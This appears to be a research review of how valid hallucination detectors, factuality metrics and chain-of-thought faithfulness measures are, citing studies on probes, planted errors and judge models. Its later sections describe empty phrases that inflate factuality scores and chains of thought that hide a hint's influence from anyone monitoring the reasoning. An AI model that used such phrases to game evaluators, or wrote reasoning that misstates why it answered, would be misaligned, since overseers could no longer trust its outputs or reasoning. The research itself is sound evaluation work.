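The positive result in *PARALLAX*, an AUROC of about 0.91 for two probes, depends on HaluBench's responses being freely generated. According to Ravi and colleagues, who built the benchmark, models freely wrote the responses in only 900 of its 15,000 items, those from RAGTruth. About 10,000 items come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four datasets about finance, medicine and reading comprehension. Half of the answers in those 4,000 items are correct, and GPT-4o altered the other half, under instructions to change a correct answer subtly so that it still looked valid but was wrong according to the source.

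Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew 500 items from HaluBench but do not state which ones. A random sample would include about 30 free responses, and most of the rest would come from the HaluEval material that they exclude from their conclusions. They also say that an automatic judge produced the labels, but most of the labels record whether somebody asked a model to make the answer false. The labels are fairly accurate, since expert annotators agreed with 94% of a sample of 200. But answers made false on request may differ from the errors a model makes when asked to answer correctly.

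Several results suggest that the probes were responding at least partly to how the false answers were made:

- All eight methods that scored above 0.75 on HaluBench train a classifier on labelled examples, so they could learn any feature that separates the two groups.
- Twenty training examples were enough for the best method to reach its full performance.
- SAPLMA did about as well with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (0.90) as with Llama 3.3 70B (0.91), whereas on TruthfulQA the larger model had a clear advantage.
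- A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.73 on HaluBench, but one trained on HaluBench reached only 0.52 on RAGTruth.

SAPLMA's score of only 0.54 on HaluEval itself counts against this explanation, though the different prompt format there might be responsible. The probes might also be legitimately detecting answers that contradict the source, since HaluBench supplies one with each question and even a small model may detect the contradiction. A probe trained on HaluBench and tested on natural errors from the same kinds of document would help to distinguish these explanations.

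For part of its data, *HalluMix* (2025) creates hallucinated examples by pairing published summaries with unrelated documents instead of altering the summaries' wording. It assumes that the summaries are faithful to their original documents. Because any summary can appear in either class, its style does not indicate its label. But a detector can succeed by checking whether the summary and the document share a topic, which would not help it detect a single wrong date.

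### Shortcuts in the question

Free generation removes the clues in supplied answers, but the questions can still contain clues to the label. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies probes that use the hidden state following the question to predict an error before the model answers. That state contains information about the question, such as its topic, and about what the model knows. Seo and colleagues want to credit the probe only for using the latter, which they call self-awareness.

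Hallucination benchmarks can contain three main shortcuts. First, some questions have several right answers, but the dataset lists only one. If a question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field and the dataset accepts only physics, another correct answer counts as a hallucination, and a probe can learn that answers to questions of this form tend to be marked wrong. Second, some topics are harder for a given model than others. Third, a guesser has a 50% chance of being right when a question offers two options, but almost no chance when it is open-ended.

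A detector can achieve a high AUROC by using only the topic of each question. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 science questions correctly but only 30 of 100 history questions. A detector that gives every history question the same high hallucination score and every science question the same low one has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. Within each subject, its AUROC is 0.50, so it can't help a user decide which history answers to trust.

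To estimate the size of such effects, Seo and colleagues first recorded which questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict this. They then passed the same questions through sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a numerical summary of its meaning. A second classifier used these summaries to predict Llama's successes and failures. They call its performance the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and subtract it:

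model-side contribution ≈ probe's AUROC − AQE

The reasoning is that sBERT can recognise topics and question types but is too small to know many of the answers. The table shows the results for three datasets, before and after changes meant to remove shortcuts. "New topics" means the training and test questions come from different subject areas.

| Dataset | Probe | Question alone (AQE) | Difference |
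|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.575 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new topics and no two-option questions | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the question alone supplies 84% of the probe's advantage over chance. Reporting only the probe's score of 0.888 would therefore misrepresent what it found in Llama's hidden states. The score fell to 0.703 on new topics, which confirms that much of the probe's success depended on familiar ones. Results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter version, where the probe beat the question alone by only 0.029 on the original ParaRel.

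The subtraction is inexact because AUROCs are not additive. If the question and the model's knowledge carry overlapping information, the method attributes all of the overlap to the question. A probe might detect on its own that Llama knows little history, and AQE would still count this as a shortcut. The difference therefore measures incremental validity, or what the hidden state adds to the question, and the model-side information might do much better by itself. The second classifier also learns where the model is weak, because it is trained on that model's record of right and wrong answers, although Seo and colleagues describe AQE as involving no information about the tested model.

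A company that wants to flag doubtful answers can reasonably use topic as a shortcut, as long as its customers keep asking about the same subjects. The same shortcut is a problem for the claim that a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge. Seo and colleagues criticise SelfAware, a dataset whose name suggests a test of self-knowledge, on these grounds. It labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of which model is tested, so a classifier could get a perfect score without access to any model's hidden states.

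Seo and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the probability of the first token when Llama has to answer in one word. On ParaRel with new topics, its AUROC was 0.731, higher than the hidden-state probe's. Part of that 0.731 may come from differences between subjects, because the score can be lower on average for history than for science even if, as they argue, a single number can't encode details about the question. Computing the AUROC within each subject would settle this.

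### Pairing each answer with both verdicts

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to use the labels to remove clues. They had three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters write their own answers to trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe predicts whether the added word is correct.

| Answer | Added word | Label |
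|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agreement |
| Correct | False | Disagreement |
| Wrong | True | Disagreement |
| Wrong | False | Agreement |

The training data contain equal numbers of each kind of example, so half the answers of any given length, topic or style have the label "agreement". The added word alone does not predict the label either. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a probe can beat chance only by combining the added word with the model's internal representation of whether the answer is correct.

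They trained the probes on TriviaQA alone and tested them on questions from HaluEval and PopQA. They used none of HaluEval's supplied answers or passages, so the clue in *PARALLAX* could not help the probes. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes that predict "correct" or "wrong" from the last token of the answer.

| Model | HaluEval, four classes | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, four classes | PopQA, ordinary |
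|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes had scored higher for Gemma and Llama, which fits the idea that they had learned clues specific to that dataset. The HaluEval figures are also closer to DRIFT's 0.62 on freely written answers than to its 0.96 on supplied answers.

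Balancing the classes does not remove every shortcut. Suppose that 80% of wrong answers are long and 80% of correct ones are short. A classifier can predict "agreement" when "False" follows a long answer or "True" follows a short one, and "disagreement" otherwise. It will be right 80% of the time in all four classes without using any information about the facts. The small neural networks behind the main results can express this rule, although a linear classifier that only adds up length and the added word cannot. Some linear probes in the study also transferred to HaluEval, with AUROCs up to 0.70. This transfer is harder to explain by length unless the model's own layers had already combined length with the added word.

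Transfer to new datasets is good evidence that a probe does not rely on a shortcut found only in TriviaQA, but weaker evidence against a shortcut that all three datasets share, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be longer. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and the models often replied with a request for clarification, which is automatically labelled wrong. A probe could therefore also raise its score on PopQA by recognising such requests.

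The comparison with ordinary probes also changes both the labels and the position of the hidden state, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. The four-class probes use the hidden state at the added word, while the ordinary ones use the end of the answer. Adding "True" may lead the model to assess its answer, much as P(True) does, and this could improve the signal whatever the labels. The four-class probes still worked for Gemma when applied at the end of TriviaQA answers, but they were near chance for Llama and not significantly better than chance for Qwen.

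### Errors despite knowing the facts

Even with balanced labels, a benchmark still counts all wrong answers as one kind of error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built Scientist QA in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* to distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in using knowledge the model has. Each question describes one of two similar scientists, and the model has to choose which one. Most of the description fits both, but a final fact rules one out. Separate questions test whether the model knows the relevant facts about each person.

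One question describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that answers "Einstein" may still know who formulated the theory. On 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.50% and 37.23% of the time. The models made many of these errors despite answering the separate questions correctly. Because a guesser would be right half the time, the error rates understate how often the models failed to use the decisive fact.

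This design avoids several of the clues described above because the models make the errors themselves, every answer is one of two names, and the correct choice is known without a judge model. The separate questions also allow a sharper test of a detector. A score that measures missing knowledge should be high when a model lacks the relevant knowledge and lower when it has it but chooses wrongly. An AUROC computed over both kinds of error would hide that difference. Since a model that overlooks the word "not" hasn't made anything up, researchers would also have to decide whether the second kind of error belongs in a hallucination benchmark.

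Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in training data. In simplified form, their result is:

odds of the wrong answer ≳ (frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the correct one) × (model's confidence in the wrong answer given the first / its confidence in the right answer given the second)

The derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two associations. This amounts to assuming that the model doesn't use the decisive fact, which is what needs explaining. Models with error rates of a few per cent evidently use that fact in most cases, so the formula can apply to only some of the questions.

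If frequency does cause many of the errors, wrong answers in Scientist QA will tend to name the more famous scientist. A program that counts how often each name appears online could then detect errors without access to the model, so researchers should compare any detector they test on these questions with that count.

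## Experiments that change one property of the text

A researcher can test which property of a text a metric responds to by changing only that property and scoring both versions. A correlation between the metric and the labels can't show this, because length, topic and wording often vary along with correctness. A source faithfulness score should fall when someone replaces a correct date with a wrong one and stay the same when someone only rewords the sentence. Such experiments apply the causal account of validity by Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

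Testing a metric requires both edits that add errors and edits that preserve meaning. A metric that only penalizes differences from a reference text would pass a test made up of planted errors, even though it also penalizes every paraphrase. A metric that gives every text the same score would pass a test made up of paraphrases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judge models, therefore combines edits that should reverse a judge's verdict with changes of layout, wording and length that should not affect it.

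### Five conditions for a factuality metric

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out an early version of such tests for metrics that compare a summary with its source. They proposed five conditions:

- boundedness: the score lies between that of a random, unrelated summary and that of the reference summary supplied with the dataset;
- sensitivity: the score follows the summary's level of factuality;
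- robustness: it does so for different types of error;
- generality: the other conditions hold in different domains;
- human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgements of factuality.

To test sensitivity, researchers planted up to three errors in reference summaries of news articles and conversations. The errors changed either entities, such as names, or something else, such as whether a verb was negated. ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that two texts share, gave the correct one-sentence news summaries an average of 10.61. The average rose to 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 with one, two and three non-entity errors. ROUGE-L, the formula behind many of the faulty labels discussed earlier, also rose. Both scores fell when the errors involved entities, so a test with only entity errors would have missed the problem.

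Gabriel and colleagues measured a metric's sensitivity by correlating the number of errors with the average score at each error level. With only three levels, the correlation is between −0.87 and −1 whenever the average falls at each step, however small the fall. When they planted entity errors in the one-sentence summaries, BERTScore fell from 83.5 with one error to 83.2 with three. FEQA, which generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source, fell from 23.2 to 15.8, yet both metrics had a correlation of −1.00. The correlation shows whether a metric's average score falls as errors increase, but not whether the metric can detect an error in a single summary.

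### Hidden-state statistics and five kinds of bad answer

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, applied the same approach to scores computed from a model's internals. They used a template in which the question might be "What is 46 × 53?" and the correct reply "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Other questions asked for the year of a historical event or how often a word appears in a sequence. The researchers then altered the template in five ways:

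- incorrectness: they added a number to the answer;
- under-confidence: they inserted a word such as "probably" before the answer;
- irrelevance: they changed the question in the prompt but not the one repeated in the reply;
- incoherence: they repeated the reply several times with different answers;
- incompleteness: they ended the reply early.

Three statistics come from running Llama 3.1 8B on the questions and replies. The hidden score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, as in EigenScore, but it measures the spread of the tokens in one text rather than of ten sampled answers. Matrix entropy is the entropy of the same eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to 1. The attention score is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, pooling the three domains and treating higher values of each statistic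 as signs of hallucination.

| Property changed | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Under-confidence | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevance | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherence | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three statistics responded much more to irrelevance than to factual error. An AUROC of 0.03 also indicates a strong response, but in the wrong direction, because a reply that contradicted itself several times nearly always had a lower hidden score than a correct one. These are best-case figures, since each comes from whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the highest AUROC.

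Length may partly explain the results for incoherence and incompleteness, since repeating a reply makes it longer and cutting it off makes it shorter. Matrix entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, so it can rise higher in a longer text. The attention score tends to fall with length. If every token divided its attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens, the tenth token would give itself a weight of 1/10 and the hundredth only 1/100. Both statistics moved in the direction expected from the change in length. As with the repeated sentences in *The Illusion of Progress*, these edits changed more than one property. Repeating the correct reply without changing its answer would show how much of the incoherence result comes from contradiction.

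Under-confidence is a useful check because a hesitant reply such as "probably 2438" is still correct. On the multiplication questions, all three statistics detected hesitant replies with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for the most severe wrong answers. A measure of factual error should not detect the word "probably" more reliably than a wrong number.

The hidden score's performance also varied by domain. For the most severe errors, its AUROC was 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. It was only 0.57 when the domains were pooled, because the score's typical value differed more between domains than between right and wrong answers. These differences hid a signal that was present within some domains, whereas differences between topics in the previous section's benchmarks could make a detector look better than it was.

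To remove these differences, Yeats and colleagues compared each reply with altered copies of itself. They changed its answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, computed the statistic for all six copies, and calculated:

normalised score = (score of the reply − average score of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' scores

With all domains pooled, normalisation raised the AUROC for the mildest errors from about 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96. The normalised score therefore responds to the property that the original statistics mostly missed.

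The method requires knowing where the answer is and having suitable alternatives to it, which is easy with numbers and harder with explanations. The experiment's design may also have improved its results, because when a wrong answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of its six altered copies contains the right answer. Tests on longer answers that the model wrote itself would show whether the gain extends beyond the template.

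### Corrections and harmless edits

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024; later version at NeurIPS 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tested six metrics of source faithfulness, which they call factuality metrics. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's verdicts on summaries using six shallow features, including the word pairs a summary shares with its source, its proportion of new words and how much shorter it is than the source.

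On datasets it had not seen, the network did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval, and better than them on dialogue summaries. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4 judge. Ramprasad and Wallace also trained networks on the same features to predict each metric's scores. The predictions had moderate to strong rank correlations with the actual scores, with the weakest for UniEval and the GPT-4 judge.

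Faithful summaries tend to reuse words from the source, so these correlations don't prove that the metrics rely on shallow features. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore edited summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source, each of which was paired with a minimally corrected version. They had GPT-4 rewrite the inconsistent summaries in ways that should not correct anything, such as by paraphrasing them, shuffling their sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. The table summarises the average changes in score, which the paper presents mainly in charts.

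| Metric | After a real correction | After adding an irrelevant source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change | Among the largest rises |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise at most | Among the largest rises |
| UniEval | Small rise | Similar to a correction |
| AlignScore | Large rise | Similar to a correction |
| MiniCheck | Large rise | Smaller than a correction |
| GPT-4 judge | Large rise | Smaller than a correction |

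Whether the added sentence should raise the score depends on the construct. The score should stay the same if the metric is meant to detect whether a summary contains any error, and rise a little if it is meant to measure the share of supported statements. Suppose a summary makes three statements, one of them false. Adding a supported statement raises the share from 2/3 to 3/4, a gain of 0.08, while correcting the false one raises it to 1, a gain of 0.33. Even under this more lenient definition, the addition should raise the score only a quarter as much as the correction. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fail under both definitions, and AlignScore and UniEval are hard to defend under either.

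Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on human-written summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. The following averages are for court judgments, where scores changed most.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
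| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 on court judgments but by no more than 0.02 on stories and scientific papers. SummaC-Conv looked very stable on the stories, where its average stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 after every edit. But its average for the original human-written summaries was only 0.23, and a metric that scores almost everything at 0.23 would pass this test even if it measured nothing. Mujahid and colleagues did not also plant errors, so their results don't show whether a stable score reflects robustness or insensitivity.

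The large score drops after adding negations need a different explanation, which may be that the edits changed the meaning. The edits were meant to add logically equivalent negations, such as turning "expensive" into "not inexpensive", and both studies found that MiniCheck and UniEval scored the edited summaries much lower. However, an entailment model judged that 54% to 68% of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to checking sentences one at a time, and suggest that the summary as a whole might keep its meaning.

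The paper's own example suggests that an edit can't be assumed harmless without checking it. The original summary states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids, usually in large datasets. In GPT-4o's version, the networks do not learn from such observations, and "large" becomes "small". MiniCheck's lower score for this text may have been correct.

Evidence from unedited text supports the finding about paraphrases. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-evaluated five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found them biased against outputs that were heavily paraphrased or that drew on distant parts of the source.

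### Raising a score with an empty phrase

Ramprasad and Wallace next tried to raise scores without improving the summaries. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric rated highest, and found several, including "document discusses". They then tested the fragment "the document discusses", along with a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the source.

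On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. The next table gives four examples that the researchers picked for illustration, with the fragment as the phrase for MiniCheck and the assertion for the others.

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
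|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last figure is the average of the other two, as it would be if the metric scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. A near-perfect score for the phrase alone is understandable, since a document does discuss something. The problem is that averaging lets an empty sentence offset a false one. Using the lowest sentence score instead would keep the MiniCheck example at 0.005, but one mistaken low score could then give a long, accurate summary a low score overall. In the other two examples, the score rose by more than averaging would explain.

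Adding a generic remark about complex topics, which mentioned neither the summary nor the source, lowered the scores on every metric. The phrases left QuestEval almost unchanged and lowered the GPT-4 judge's scores. When asked to explain its scores, the judge sometimes identified the phrase as misleading. But its scores wrongly rose when a disclaimer about possible differences of interpretation replaced the whole summary.

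The effect is large enough to matter for leaderboards. On 115 pairs of documents and summaries, Ramprasad and Wallace found that replacing the summary with an empty phrase raised scores on SummaC-Conv and the specialised metrics three to eight times as much as switching from smaller summarisation models to large ones such as GPT-4.

### Newer judge models

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. For each of 100 questions, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the reference answer, then four versions with more and more errors. In one example about US independence, the first altered version moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The fourth gives the year as 1781 and describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule.

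Six open-weight judge models compared each version with the reference and rated it from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated with the level of error at −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. RAGAS, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o mini. Part of that gap could be due to the different models. Llama 3.3 70B allows a closer comparison, with a correlation of −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims and an entailment model checked them.

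The design favours methods that count claims, because each level alters a similar share of the facts. A judge that gives the lowest rating whenever an answer names the wrong country would track the levels less closely, but many readers would agree with its rating. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not test harmless edits. They point out that a metric can track planted errors closely even if empty sentences easily inflate its scores.

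In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used more recent judges and less artificial errors. They changed one fact in the passages that a model would use to answer a question. For example, they changed the rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games after Caitlin Clark's debut from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages, so the errors were planted, but the models wrote the sentences containing them as they normally would. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages.

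The judges caught between 78% and 91% of the answers that had adopted the false claim, depending on which model wrote the answer and which judged it. They raised no false alarms in 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original fact. They caught only 67% of the errors in answers that included both the true and the false version. Because all three judges saw the same answers, the design also tests whether models judge their own writing more leniently. Judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch the planted error in answers they had written themselves, a difference well within the margin of error.

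The judges also flagged some answers that avoided the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 of these apparent false alarms, and none was a genuine one. Most of the answers contained another error, and the rest were unclear or mislabeled. Labels based on a manipulation record only whether the planted error is present, so they can make correct verdicts look like mistakes when a judge looks for errors of any kind.

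### Planted errors and ordinary errors

A metric that detects planted errors may still miss the ones models make on their own. Gharsallah and colleagues cite BUMP, a 2023 benchmark in which people wrote every error because errors written by models were systematically different. Gharsallah and colleagues also had two evaluators compare model-written errors with an expert's without knowing which were which, and 82.5% of the comparisons were ties. This suggests that the model-written edits were of good quality, but the expert's errors were also deliberate, so the comparison does not show whether planted errors resemble the ones models make on their own.

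*GO FIGURE* directly compares planted errors with natural ones. Gabriel and colleagues annotated 500 model-written summaries, 250 of news and 250 of conversations, and correlated each metric with the level of error. A valid metric should correlate negatively. FEQA had responded strongly to planted errors, but its correlations were 0.04 and −0.03. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which had moved in the wrong direction on planted news errors, both had a correlation of 0.07 on the news summaries. In these data, failing the test with planted errors predicted performance on natural errors better than passing it did, although even the best correlation was only −0.17.

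The hidden-state results also may not apply to real hallucinations, because Llama was given replies it had not generated. Yeats and colleagues argue that the model cannot distinguish these replies from its own, so its hidden states are a reasonable substitute for those of a real hallucination. This substitution needs testing for each statistic, because on HaluEval the DRIFT probe did far worse on the model's own answers than on supplied ones.

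Conversely, a metric can fail these experiments and still predict errors in ordinary use. For example, the network trained on six shallow features cannot check a date or a name against the source, yet it predicted people's verdicts about as well as several published metrics. If unsupported statements usually contain words that are not in the source, counting those words will find many of the statements. Someone who only needs to sort summaries from a familiar system can use such a score. Its accuracy depends on the link between new words and errors, which may weaken when a different model writes the summaries or when developers optimise the score.

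## Metrics for the faithfulness of written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's answer, whether or not a source document supports it. This reasoning is usually a chain of thought, the series of steps a model writes before it answers. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning relies on that reasoning being faithful. Most faithfulness metrics are experiments in which researchers change the model's prompt, written reasoning or parameters and use the effect on the answer as the score.

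Shen, Wang and colleagues point out in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) that there is no direct ground truth for the faithfulness of a chain of thought, because nobody can observe the reasoning path inside the model. Whether the answer is correct doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful, since a model can guess an answer and then write a valid argument for it, or accurately record the mistake that led to a wrong answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues doubt that human raters can judge faithfulness either, because nobody can trace how billions of parameters produce a prediction. Every metric therefore measures an observable proxy for faithfulness.

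### How the measures work

To measure hint acknowledgment, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the responses that switched to the hinted answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgment rate = switched responses that acknowledge the hint / all switched responses

Hint-based tests of faithfulness assume that the hint caused the model to switch answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* shows that this assumption can fail when answers vary from sample to sample. It reports results on questions that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When asked these questions again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them.

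Four other measures alter the chain of thought itself. They date from 2023, and Sun and colleagues used these versions:

- early answering: cut a third of the chain and ask for the answer immediately;
- added mistakes: have a helper model replace a word with its opposite, then let the tested model continue from there;
- filler tokens: replace the chain with dots;
- paraphrase: have the helper reword the first part of the chain, then let the tested model write the rest.

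The score is the change in the probability of the original answer:

score = P(original answer | original chain) − P(original answer | altered chain)

A large drop under early answering, added mistakes or filler tokens counts as evidence of faithfulness, because the answer evidently depended on the chain of thought. Under paraphrase, the score should be close to 0, because the meaning has not changed.

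Without editing the text, CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the chain of thought, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions. A score near 1 means that the answer and the chain depended on the same parts of the question. This is a form of consistency, and two different processes could still depend on the same words.

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues change the model instead. A program splits the chain into steps. For each step, it trains a copy of the model to make the step's informative words unlikely, while keeping the copy's behaviour on other material as stable as possible. The copy then answers the same question. In the original version, the chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Sun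 and colleagues also use the share of steps whose unlearning changes it.

The original version has a length problem like the one in RAGTruth. Longer chains are more likely to count as faithful, because training damage could change the answer at each extra step. The method also suits mathematics less well than some other subjects, because the informative words in mathematics are numbers and operators, and suppressing those can disrupt unrelated calculations.

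These measures can produce opposite results for the same chain. Suppose a model can work out 17 × 6 without writing anything, but writes a correct calculation that matches what it did internally. It still answers 102 when the chain is cut short or replaced with dots, so the chain counts as unfaithful under the early answering and filler token tests. It also answers 102 when the chain is paraphrased, so the chain counts as faithful under the paraphrase test. Hint acknowledgment can be scored only when a hint changes the answer.

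The example also suggests a confound, which is whether the model needs to write down its reasoning at all. In Sun and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B had an early-answering score of 0.03 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 0.70 on LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles. The model's written reasoning may be less faithful on the science questions, but it is at least as likely that the model can answer many of them without the rest of the written reasoning.

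### Three classifiers on the same traces

Even a single measure can give several results, because somebody has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much that decision matters. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 chains:

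- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4%;
- a pipeline that used the same patterns and then had three language models vote on the remaining chains found one in 82.6%;
- a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the hint had served as a reason for the answer in 69.7%.

The gap between the patterns and the pipeline is weak evidence about validity, because the pipeline can only add to what the patterns find. The published pattern figures also conflict, since the rates for the five hint types average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, not the published 74.4%. Comparing the pipeline with the Claude judge is more informative.

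| Hint type | Cases | Pipeline | Claude judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests an answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (the answer appears in data about the question) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader (the answer appears in grading code) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
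| Unethical (the answer supposedly comes from improper access) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For sycophancy hints, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.06, but the disagreement was almost all in one direction. The judge applied a stricter standard to nearly the same evidence, rejecting 883 chains that the pipeline accepted and accepting only two that the pipeline rejected. Given how often each classifier accepted a chain, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064.

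For grader hints, the two rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points, but the classifiers disagreed on 543 chains (19%). The pipeline alone accepted 313 of these and the judge alone accepted 230, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals. Two studies could therefore report nearly the same faithfulness rate but classify about one chain in five differently.

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under the Claude judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The overall rates also depend on the mix of hint types. If the five types counted equally, the pipeline's rate would fall from 82.6% to 79.1% and the judge's from 69.7% to 63.3%.

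### Mention and dependence

Young traces the disagreement to two constructs, mention and dependence. In a typical disputed chain, the model notes that a professor suggested answer B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrived at B. The chain passes a test of mention because the hint appears in the text, but fails a test of dependence because it presents the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer. Both readings are defensible, and calling both results "faithfulness" risks the jingle fallacy.

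Which construct matters depends on the reader's purpose. A mention of the hint is enough for someone checking whether the model noticed it, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B would be misled by the chemistry, since the model had given another answer before it saw the hint. The study has no human labels, so it cannot establish which classifier applies either definition more accurately. Both classifiers judge dependence, if they judge it at all, from what the chain says, and neither tests whether the answer actually depended on the hint or on the written steps.

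An answer can depend on a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention the hint does not by itself prove a chain unfaithful. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) describes results on mathematics problems in 11 languages. Cutting or corrupting the chains showed that models relied on them more in other languages than in English, yet nearly all chains left misleading hints unmentioned. The hint may have shaped the written steps, which then determined the answer. The early-answering test would count such a chain as faithful, but the hint-acknowledgment test would not.

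### Training on one metric

If several metrics measure the same property, a model that improves on one should improve on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with FaithMATE. They had a model write 40 chains for each question, scored them with one metric, and selected the highest- and lowest-scoring chains. They then trained the model either to imitate the top chain or to prefer it to the bottom one, and measured the trained model with every metric. The study covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and six metrics: the four that alter the chain, CC-SHAP and unlearning. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only to evaluate the trained models.

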